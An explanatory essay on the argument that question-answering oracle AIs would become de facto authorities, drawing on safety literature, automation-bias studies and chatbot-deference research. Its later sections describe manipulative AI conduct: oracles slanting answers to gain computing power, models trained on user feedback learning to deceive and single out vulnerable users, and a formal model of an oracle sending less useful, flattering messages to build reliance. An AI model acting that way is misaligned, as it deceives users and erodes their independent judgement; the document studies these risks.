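# The Argument That Oracle AIs Would Become De Facto Authorities

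## What an oracle AI is, and the argument that it would become an authority

An oracle AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. Writers on AI safety usually have in mind an oracle with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the ability to perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including unfamiliar ones. Some of them have proposed it as safer to build than an equally able machine that acts. One objection is that even if the machine only ever answered questions, people would come to follow its answers on most decisions, and it would then shape the world much as an acting machine would.

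In this literature, an agent is an AI that chooses and carries out actions itself in pursuit of a goal. An agent with the goal of reducing a city's traffic jams would retime the lights. If the city's engineer instead asks an oracle how to reduce the jams, it gives her a timetable for the lights, which she can put into effect herself or ignore. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a more modest machine, a tool AI, which computes and displays what someone asks for and pursues no goal of its own. A tool might show the engineer the expected travel times for any timetable she tried. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI, treats Karnofsky's tool as a kind of oracle. An oracle may have a goal, such as answering as accurately as it can, while a tool has none, but the two could look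 identical to the engineer. The objection applies to both because it concerns what she does with the answer.

Deference is acting on an answer because of its source, without judging its content for oneself. A de facto authority is a source whose answers people regularly follow as if they were binding, whether or not anyone granted it that right and whether or not it deserves it. A satnav has a little of this authority in a strange city, where most drivers follow its directions although nobody appointed it to direct them.

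An oracle looked safe for two reasons. An agent indifferent to human welfare can do harm directly, by taking resources that people need or by resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. An oracle can only affect the world through a person who acts on its answers, and that person, known as a human in the loop, can refuse. The design also seemed to spare designers from having to put human values into the machine, as they must with an agent. Sotala and Yampolskiy think those values are too complex for anyone to capture easily in a machine's goals. An oracle would supply facts and plans, and a human, who already has human values, would do the choosing.

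### The argument and its three examples

In a short passage headed "Oracles will become authorities", Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a human may nominally be in the loop but lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify the oracle's advice. They do not expand on the list, but its items describe different failures. The operator of a missile-defence system may have only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. A clerk might have no access to the data behind an answer, or have access but no reason to check it. A physicist might try to follow the derivation and fail. A person who lacks confidence can check an answer, find it wrong, and still trust the machine over her own finding because it was right every time before. Only the lack of intelligence depends on the machine being cleverer than its users. The other failures can occur with ordinary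 software, and the passage's examples come from ordinary software and offices.

One of them concerns APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a system for assessing patients in intensive care. Sotala and Yampolskiy took this case from a 1992 paper on responsible computing by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn. The worry was that as doctors put more trust in APACHE, acting on its recommendations might become automatic and challenging them difficult, until the system in effect determined clinical decisions.

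APACHE produces a score, which is less than the word "recommendations" suggests. As Soares and Dongelmans (2017) describe it in *Why should we not use APACHE II for performance measurement and benchmarking?*, staff enter clinical and laboratory measurements from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, and the system returns a measure of how ill the patient is and a probability that he will die in hospital. The second version, released in 1985, was based on the records of 5,815 patients in 13 American hospitals. The fourth, according to *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (2018), uses logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns several measurements into one probability. A doctor who consults APACHE might learn that seven in ten patients like hers die in hospital, but she still has to decide what to do about it.

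The fear still had some basis, because the people behind APACHE wanted its predictions used at the bedside. A grant proposal to evaluate the third version, listed on Grantome, describes it as an automated system that gives clinicians and hospital administrators real-time estimates of the risk of death, length of stay and use of resources. In InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?*, a former employee of APACHE Medical Systems recalls the company's 1990s product as a decision-support package for those who provide care and those who pay for it. Families, physicians and insurers were meant to learn from it whether further treatment was likely to be worthwhile.

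Doctors mostly did not let prognostic models dictate their decisions. In *Hippocrates in the ICU*, a physician's account from around the end of the 1990s, Rubenfeld writes that few clinicians calculate an APACHE score before discussing the end of life with a family, and that such models are used mainly in research and quality assurance. He also reports a survey in which critical-care clinicians read descriptions of patients, each with an APACHE prediction of survival, and chose among five courses ranging from withdrawal of support to full aggressive treatment. In many of the cases, equal numbers chose opposite ends of the range. The cases were hypothetical, and a prediction can influence people without making them agree, but the clinicians would hardly have disagreed so much if the predictions had dictated their choices. Rubenfeld also cites SUPPORT, a large randomised trial with its own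 prognostic model, in which trained nurses gave doctors, patients and families detailed forecasts. The forecasts had no measurable effect on when doctors wrote orders not to resuscitate, how long patients spent in pain or in undesirable states, or the cost of care.

Two decades later, Soares and Dongelmans still held that APACHE scores should not guide decisions about individual patients, though clinicians may not always follow that rule. *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine* (2016) describes prognosis by score as an important factor in intensive care around the world for more than three decades. The two accounts can both be true if the scores have some influence on individual care but more on hospital management, where managers compare each hospital's death rate with the predicted rate and look for policies to copy. That is much less authority than a machine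 would have if its output decided whether a patient stayed on a ventilator.

So APACHE is poor evidence for the argument, and it is evidence against a crude version in which a good record is enough to produce obedience. Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that the doctors' resistance had particular causes. Rubenfeld mentions clinicians' overconfidence in their own forecasts and their reluctance to apply group statistics to individual patients. An oracle would answer the question about the individual patient rather than offer a group statistic, and it would say what to do and why. We can't tell from the history of APACHE whether doctors would still resist.

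Sotala and Yampolskiy took their example from Friedman and Kahn, who had recommended the kind of system that Sotala and Yampolskiy were doubting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Friedman and Kahn thought people were especially likely to feel that they had handed a decision to a computer when the computer acts without human oversight, when it has become established as an expert in its field, and when they use some types of instructional technology. One of their remedies was the "open-loop" system, which recommends a course of action that its user may or may not follow. An oracle is an open-loop system by definition. The two positions can be reconciled, since users may treat a system as the established expert even if it only makes recommendations, but in that case the open-loop design offers little protection.

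In the example of the officials, people can defer to the machine without believing it. Sotala and Yampolskiy credit the example to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observe that modern bureaucrats often follow established procedure to the letter, because a person who exercises judgement can be blamed for the result. Dutifully following an AGI's recommendations would protect them from blame even better. If an official follows the answer and it turns out badly, the fault lies with the system or with whoever bought it, whereas if she overrides the answer and that turns out badly, the fault is hers alone. She may therefore sign even if she privately thinks the oracle is mistaken. More time or better training in how to check the answer would not help, because she would still have no reason to act on what she found.

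Public administration has moved some way in this direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that in a number of countries computer systems do much of the work of deciding on student loans, benefits, tax returns and speeding fines. It cites Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who found that responsibility had passed from officials who meet the public to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into algorithms. The officials lost their discretion because the systems were designed to remove it, not because they gradually stopped using it. Citizens can also, at least in principle, sue the people now responsible or vote them out. If an oracle worked out its advice by reasoning that nobody wrote and nobody can follow, there would be no such group to hold responsible.

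The boldest example, which Sotala and Yampolskiy report from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, involves existing military robots that try to detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. To the extent that the soldiers have come to trust the robot, one could describe them as carrying out its orders. Giving the robot its own gun would then only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger. Advising and acting would amount to the same thing if the soldier's decision to fire were really a formality, but the passage doesn't establish that this is true in any army, and it gives no figures on how often soldiers hold their fire.

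In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried an automated tracking and targeting system called Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither captain disputed the cruiser's identification, because both thought Aegis gave its crew information they did not have. The case is not an exact match for an oracle, since the captains deferred to another crew with a better machine, and that crew, not the machine, fired. But the captains did not speak up even though their own identification was correct, which is the failure of confidence on Sotala and Yampolskiy's list.

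### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

1. An oracle's answers are usually good, and often better than its users could have reached alone.
2. Checking an answer properly is costly, and for some answers it is impossible.
3. So people come to follow the answers without checking them.
4. When people follow the answers on most decisions that matter, the answers settle the outcomes.
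5. So an oracle needs safe values, as an agent does.

People would soon stop consulting an oracle that was often and visibly wrong, so the argument applies most strongly to one that has earned its users' trust. The prediction that people will stop checking answers that are usually good and take effort to check can be false, as it largely was for the doctors who used APACHE. The claim about outcomes also depends on how many people defer to the oracle, and on how many subjects. An engineer who always follows an oracle's advice about traffic lights gives up control of only the traffic lights.

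An oracle would need good values because people would ask it what they ought to do, which they don't ask a pocket calculator, however much they rely on it. The engineer's timetable trades shorter journeys on the main road against noise in the side streets, and the oracle has to weigh the two whether or not she asks it to. She can object to the weighting if she reads the answer critically, but otherwise the city gets the machine's weighting. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore conclude that even purely advisory systems will need to be explicitly designed not to give advice that goes against human values. They add Yudkowsky's point that an oracle might choose a plan beyond human comprehension, which even a perfectly conscientious reader could not evaluate.

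If the argument is right, the problem of values still arises for an oracle, even though the design seemed to avoid it. An oracle could still be less dangerous than an agent, and Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves judge a pure oracle to be the safer of the two.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, is the best-known earlier study of oracles. It points out that a confined oracle can still gain great influence, because people carry its answers into the outside world. Even an oracle that repeatedly answered "undetermined" could steer development, since its makers would presumably drop the lines of work that produced that answer and pursue the others. Although the paper has no section on deference, it warns that blindly applying a large plan from an oracle could be disastrous. That warning is close to the later argument, but it is advice to users,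 which Sotala and Yampolskiy turned into a forecast of how users will behave.

Armstrong's 2013 chapter on the risks of oracle AI also lists dependence as a risk. People defer to an oracle when they accept its answers without checking them, and depend on it when they can no longer do without it. A firm can depend on its accounting software and still audit every figure, and a tourist can defer to a guidebook she could throw away tomorrow. In discussing confinement, Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that an AGI on which people had grown reliant might become impossible to reset or modify. An oracle that people both deferred to and depended on would be in a strong position, because by the time they noticed that its advice was bad, they might be unable to stop taking it.

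### What the argument does not assume

The most familiar of the other objections to oracles is that they would manipulate their readers. Sotala and Yampolskiy give two examples. An oracle whose goal is accuracy might slant its answers to obtain more computing power, accepting some inaccuracy now in order to be more accurate later. An oracle whose goal is to answer as many questions as possible, as fast as possible, might nudge people into asking very easy ones. In both examples, the oracle has a goal that its readers' behaviour can serve. The argument about authority does not depend on such a goal, so it also covers Karnofsky's goalless tool. It applies even to an oracle that is always honest but sometimes wrong about what people value. Readers who no longer check an oracle's answers would be easier to manipulate, so anyone worried about manipulation also has reason to worry about oracles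 becoming authorities.

Misuse by an oracle's owners is nearly the opposite problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that AGIs might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control them, and an oracle could do this by answering a would-be dictator's questions well. In that case the owners know what they want and use the machine to get it. The argument about authority concerns owners who may be entirely decent but have stopped making the decisions themselves.

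Another objection is that people would turn oracles into agents. Sotala and Yampolskiy give this objection the most weight, concluding that oracles cannot by themselves solve the problem of AGI risk because the change would be fairly easy to make and many people would have a motive. Trading algorithms already buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a human to approve each order. Citing Wallach and Allen, Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the American military hopes eventually to move the operators of armed robots from "in the loop", where a person gives the order to fire, to "on the loop", where a person watches and can interfere. Even a single desperate owner might make the change, and they cite James Miller's point that someone close to death could rationally free a dangerous AGI for a small chance of rescue.

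A strictly enforced ban on such conversions would fully answer that complaint but not the argument about authority, because the oracle would still give advice and people would still follow it. The sniper robot example connects the two, because once soldiers fire wherever the robot points, an army needs to change very little to arm it.

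## Why people stop checking an oracle's answers

Even people who are neither lazy nor gullible may stop checking an oracle's answers. Someone who cares only about being right can have good reason to defer to an accurate oracle, and lack of time, fear of blame and lack of practice can each make her more likely to defer.

### Deferring is often the better bet

Suppose someone asks an oracle many yes/no questions and also answers each one herself. The oracle is right 95% of the time, and she is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that she is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the oracle gets wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Only the oracle is right on 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of the questions, and only she is right on 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, so they disagree on 23%. When they disagree, the oracle is right about 83% of the time (0.19/0.23). If the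 oracle's accuracy rises to 99%, it is right in about 96% of their disagreements.

A person who knows only that her answer differs from the oracle's will therefore make more errors by overriding it than by deferring to it. Over a thousand questions, she would correct 40 of the oracle's errors and introduce 190 of her own. These figures assume that her errors are independent of the oracle's, but overriding would lower her accuracy even in the best case for her, where the oracle's 50 errors all fall on questions she gets right. They would then disagree on 250 questions, and the oracle would be right on 200 of them.

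Overriding an oracle makes sense when the user has evidence it lacks. A traffic engineer, for example, may know that a bridge closed this morning and that the oracle has no record of it. She may also be much more accurate on some kinds of question than she is on average, and she should trust her own answer wherever she is more accurate than the oracle. If the oracle is right 99% of the time, there will be few such questions.

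By deferring, she gets 40 questions in a thousand wrong that she would have got right on her own. That may be acceptable if the oracle's errors are random. But if they are biased, say towards fast traffic and against quiet side streets, she accepts every one of them by always deferring. The calculation also assumes that somebody could eventually look up the right answer to each question, which nobody can do for a question like whether to leave a marriage.

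Medical trials suggest that doctors already face this bet. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors working with AI. In one, access to the language model GPT-4 did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning by a statistically significant amount, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other two, doctors did better with AI than without it, but not reliably better than the AI alone. A hospital that looked only at those scores would struggle to justify having doctors check the AI's answers.

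### Time and blame

Each check is also less likely to find an error as the oracle improves. If the person in the example investigates every disagreement with the 95% oracle, she finds that the oracle is wrong in roughly one case out of six. With the 99% oracle, it is wrong in one case out of 26. Errors that she and the oracle share produce no disagreement, so she never investigates them.

One reason people stop checking an oracle's answers is that most of them have other things to do. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained this bias by how people divide their attention. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment in which participants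 had to watch a set of gauges while doing a tracking task. An automated aid sometimes gave them wrong directives. Verifiable contrary evidence was available, but 39 of the 40 participants followed wrong directives.

Sometimes people have hardly any time to check a computer's answer. During the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using displays that Cummings calls confusing and often incorrect. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three pilots.

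Cummings herself argues that an interface can weaken people's sense of responsibility by becoming a "moral buffer", which puts psychological distance between them and the results of what they do. She thinks the effect is worse when users see the system as a legitimate authority, because they can then feel that the computer made the decision. She draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, and only 35% when he was out of sight and out of contact.

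The authority in Milgram's experiments was a man in the room, though, and Cummings offers little direct evidence that a computer can play the same role. That evidence includes interviews with 29 male computer science students, who tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. The moral buffer is best read as a plausible hypothesis about people who do not want to take responsibility for a hard decision.

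She also reports a flight simulation study in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required some participants to justify their strategies and outcomes. Those participants showed less automation bias and performed better overall. Accountability made them defer less, but it has the opposite effect on the officials who follow procedure to avoid blame, probably because the two groups have to answer for different things. Staff have a reason to check a machine's advice if their employer asks how they reached a decision, but a reason not to if the employer asks only why they departed from the advice.

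### Losing the practice of judging

A person who stops working out her own answers may get worse at it, which would give her more reason to defer to the oracle. Cummings cites the psychologist Raja Parasuraman's view that too much automation degrades skill and leaves operators less aware of their situation. If the person in the example drops from 80% accuracy to 70%, the 95% accurate oracle is right in 89% of their disagreements instead of 83%.

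*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The oracle at Delphi gave ambiguous answers, so people had to interpret them and could discover what they already wanted in the process. A coin flip can work the same way if someone notices that the result disappoints them. A chatbot gives a specific, confident answer within seconds. Cheng and colleagues therefore think that regular use may deprive people of practice in tolerating uncertainty and reaching a view, but they offer this as a motive for their study and did not measure it.

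Losing a skill does not always matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think the loss matters when people become less able to see what is true, sense what they value or act on those values. With an oracle, it also matters when people lose the skill needed to notice the oracle's mistakes.

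### What people ask chatbots to decide

People ask chatbots the kind of question the argument depends on, although many chatbots can also act and so are not pure oracles. Cheng and colleagues sort such questions by whether the user asks for a verdict or for help reaching one. They distinguish four oracle roles and pair each with an alternative.

| What the user is doing | Oracle role | Alternative role |
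|---|---|---|
| Understanding herself or others | Interpreter: is he angry with me? | Contextualizer: how else could I read his message? |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: was I rude? | Deliberator: what might make that remark rude or not? |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: which job should I take? | Strategist: how do people compare two job offers? |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: write my apology | Editor: make my draft apology shorter |

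An LLM sorted the messages. On a sample of 219, it agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

The researchers first examined just over 68,000 prompts from two public collections, WildChat (2023–24) and ThoughtTrace (2026). In both, more than 90% of the questions about understanding people or judging right and wrong took the oracle form. Questions about what to do were more evenly divided, with about 45% asking for a decision. Among personal questions in WildChat, the Interpreter and Evaluator shares rose over time, while the Strategist share fell. When Cheng and colleagues counted all the prompts, only the rise in Interpreter requests remained statistically significant.

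They then recruited 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude, who ran their own chat histories through an analysis tool and donated the results. These covered 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The oracle share of personal questions rose fairly steadily from one three-month period to the next (r = 0.80, where 1 would be a perfectly straight climb). As a share of all messages, oracle requests rose from 7.3% to 13.0%, but this trend was not statistically significant. The start of the curve is also based on very little data, since the earliest period contains only 82 messages from three people, compared with 23,714 messages from all 52 in the latest.

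Most donors misjudged how they used AI. Before seeing their results, they ranked the roles in which they used it, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group they ranked Decision-maker fourth and Deliberator second, but Decision-maker was actually first and Deliberator second from last. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like and 25 said the amount was about right. This misjudgment matters to the argument because people who believe they are only gathering considerations have no reason to guard against deferring to the AI.

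People also ask their friends for verdicts, and an experiment by Cheng and colleagues allows for this. In it, 520 people discussed a personal decision with either an acknowledged AI or an AI they believed was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of the messages to the acknowledged AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed human. The rates in the opening messages were not significantly different (29.7% and 26.4%). The gap emerged during the conversation, so it may partly reflect how each partner replied as well as what people expect of a machine. Participants changed their minds no more after talking to the acknowledged AI than after talking to the supposed human.

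The chatbot's behaviour also affected how often people made oracle requests. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people used a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed them, a challenging one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The sycophantic chatbot's share also grew significantly over the three weeks. Contradiction raised the overall rate about as much as flattery did, so people may make more of these requests when a chatbot tends to take sides.

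All of these figures count requests, so they don't measure how often people follow the answers. If someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job and then does the opposite of what it advises, the message still counts as an oracle request.

### Whether people follow the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a 2025 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice. The rate stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice, although the researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution. At the follow-up, their well-being was no better than that of the control group.

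The 75.6% figure should be discounted somewhat. It is self-reported, and 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which suggests that people say yes to this question rather easily. Participants could also have followed the advice without deferring to it, since much of it was probably sensible and they could have thought it over and agreed.

Experimenters can distinguish deference from agreement by planting errors in the machine's answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in 2025, of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.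 The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, they still got about 62% of those right. The bad advice therefore made trained doctors less accurate even though they were free to ignore it, but they did not always follow it.

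People without special expertise deferred much more often. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants reasoning puzzles with ChatGPT open beside them. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that participants consulted it more than half the time and adopted its wrong answers more than 80% of the time. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that their accuracy fell to roughly 31% with faulty advice. Even so, having the chatbot made them more confident. Participants who enjoy thinking hard caught more of the errors, and those with high trust in technology caught fewer.

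Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for the most extreme deference in ordinary use. They had a language model rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It rated each conversation's potential to lead the user to false beliefs, value judgements that are not her own, or actions that go against her values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. When the researchers included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% for conversations on relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development.

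Some of the severe cases look like clear examples of de facto authority. Users called the chatbot "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others had it write their romantic messages, emojis included, and choose when to send them, and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later said they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as a harm in itself, since children rightly defer to parents and patients to doctors. But they found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a company that trained its chatbot on such ratings could encourage these conversations.

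### When people resist

Other experts trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for the cases they were reading. On average the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, though background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help. If a hospital took this advice, its doctors' reluctance to defer to the AI would lead it to remove the human check from every case it gave to the AI.

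Pathologists have also mostly kept to their own judgments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a clinical threshold to the AI's side. They were wrong to do so in 38 of those cases, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate but made the resulting errors larger. The rate understates how readily the experts yielded when the AI disagreed with them, because the 560 assessments include cases in which it agreed. In a larger trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting its error.

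The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* committed to an estimate before they saw the machine's, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the AI before thinking about the puzzle at all. That difference and the difference in expertise probably explain much of the gap between 7% and 80%, although no experiment here compares the two arrangements. The quality of the AI's reasons also matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad.

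Laypeople can be wary too. Some show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even where it does at least as well as a person. An influential 2015 paper on it found that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a human's, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a slight aversion on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the domain and with how researchers labelled the AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), an analysis of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and that the task needs no personal touch, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. For example, they welcome it for forecasting sales but resist it for diagnosing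 skin cancer.

Contrary to that rule, Luettgau and colleagues saw no sign that people were averse to chatbots' advice on love and careers. One explanation is that the older studies mostly asked people to choose between a machine and a human, while someone with a problem at midnight may have nobody to ask but a chatbot. Among Cheng and colleagues' donors, 81% said they turned to AI for personal matters because it was available when they needed it, and 65% because it was faster or easier than asking a person. A chatbot can also tailor its answer to the user, which a sales forecast did not have to do.

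People who distrust a machine because they have seen it make mistakes would also grow less wary as the mistakes became rare. If an oracle is right 99% of the time and a user catches only some of its errors, the user may go months without seeing one.

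## How followed advice turns into control over outcomes

The danger of following an oracle's answers unchecked depends partly on whether the oracle has goals of its own. Even an oracle without goals can make a mistake that everyone then adopts as policy. An oracle rewarded for pleasing its users has an incentive to make them rely on it, and one with goals in the outside world could answer well until people trusted it, then exploit that trust.

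### One oracle, a thousand hospitals

Suppose a thousand hospitals face the same question, such as whether a new drug suits patients with a certain kidney disease. If each hospital relies on its own doctor, and each doctor has an independent 20% chance of error, about 200 hospitals will get it wrong, and the number will almost always fall between 160 and 240. If they all follow one oracle with a 5% chance of error, the expected number drops to 50, but there is a 95% chance that no hospital gets it wrong and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. Over twenty such questions, the chance of at least one unanimous error is about 64%.

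Each hospital does better by following the oracle, and so do patients on average. But an error is harder to notice when every hospital makes it. If 200 hospitals choose the wrong treatment and 800 the right one, someone can compare the results. Hospitals that all follow the oracle also lose the information in their doctors' separate judgments. A majority vote of a thousand independent doctors would almost never be wrong, although real doctors read the same journals, so their vote would be less reliable.

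Researchers call a field an algorithmic monoculture when one algorithm makes every decision of a certain type. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for any one user in isolation. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that critics have exaggerated the harm. If the number of jobs is fixed, for instance, the same number of applicants end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. That defence does not apply to the hospitals, because the number of patients who get the right drug is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that bad outcomes may be easier to trace and correct when they all come from a single algorithm, and this does apply to the hospitals.

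### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle without aims can also bring about what it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients and reserves it for those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts early death for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so these patients now die sooner. The model looks as accurate as before because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

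*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, or looking for cases in which doctors had no AI prediction or treated the patient despite a prediction of a poor outcome. The second remedy depends on doctors sometimes deciding without the AI or against it, and few would do so once an oracle had become an authority.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a simulation in which investors and consumers respond to an oracle's forecast of a company's profit. The actual profit is 70% of what it would have been without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have made 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8 and the forecast is wrong. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, so an oracle that learned only to be accurate would raise the profit by three-quarters.

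Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if people heard them. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that ruins it, while a forecast that it is sound can keep its depositors calm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that a predictor scored on accuracy can then choose among the self-fulfilling answers on other grounds. Because either forecast about the bank would prove accurate, the score doesn't settle which one the predictor gives, and that choice determines whether the bank survives.

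*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment that shows a milder version. It offered 201 people a box containing a dollar and a second box that held three dollars only if an AI had predicted that the person would leave the first box behind. For each participant, the supposed AI made the same prediction in all five rounds, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from the participants it always predicted would take both boxes. That prediction left the second box empty, so they may simply have learned to take the dollar. If so, the prediction came true because it changed the payoffs, and the AI's authority had little effect.

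### An oracle rewarded for approval

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

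In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) works out when an oracle rewarded for approval gains by making its user rely on it. In each round of his model, the user does what the oracle recommends with probability ε, called the influence coefficient, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. At ε = 0 the oracle has no effect on the world, and at ε = 1 it is in effect an agent that acts through her.

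The oracle's own messages change ε from one round to the next:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

The first term is the reliance left over from the previous round, after some has faded. The second is the new reliance, which shrinks as the user has less independence left to lose.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Share of behaviour that follows the advice | Starts at 0 |
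| η | Strength with which a message builds reliance | 0.01 |
| δ | Share of reliance that fades each round | 0 |
| α | Extra approval from a fully reliant user | 1 |
| c | Approval that a cultivating message costs now | 0.1 |
| γ | Weight of the next round's approval relative to this round's | 0.95 |

With these values, ε reaches 1% after one reliance-building message, just under 2% after two and about 63% after a hundred. If reliance also faded by 1% a round, ε would level off at 50%.

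In each round the oracle either gives the most helpful answer it can, which builds no reliance, or sends a cultivating message, which is more flattering or engaging but slightly less useful. Because it is less useful, the cultivating message gets c less approval in that round, but it raises ε. Approval rises with ε because a user who already defers to the oracle questions the same answer less and rates it higher.

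One cultivating message to a wholly independent user raises ε by η, which is worth αη in the next round. In later rounds it is worth less and less, because reliance fades and the oracle discounts the future. The total is αηγ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)). This exceeds the cost c only if the oracle is patient enough, meaning that γ is above

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

In the example γ* is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909, so an oracle with γ = 0.95 gives later rounds enough weight to cultivate the user. It loses 0.1 by sending its first cultivating message and eventually gains 0.19 from it. In an unbroken relationship it would cultivate for 64 rounds, until the user followed it about 47% of the time. It would then stop, because it would lose more than it gained by sending another such message.

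If the user's reliance resets to zero after every session, the optimal oracle starts cultivating reliance only when sessions reach 16 rounds. In a 15-round session, the opening message can benefit the oracle in 14 later rounds, for a total gain of 0.097, slightly less than the oracle loses by sending it. A 16th round raises the gain to 0.102, which is enough to exceed the loss. The outcome changes little at this point, because only the opening message is worth sending and ε rises only to 1%. The threshold also depends entirely on the values chosen. If each message built ten times as much reliance, cultivation would be worthwhile in a three-round session.

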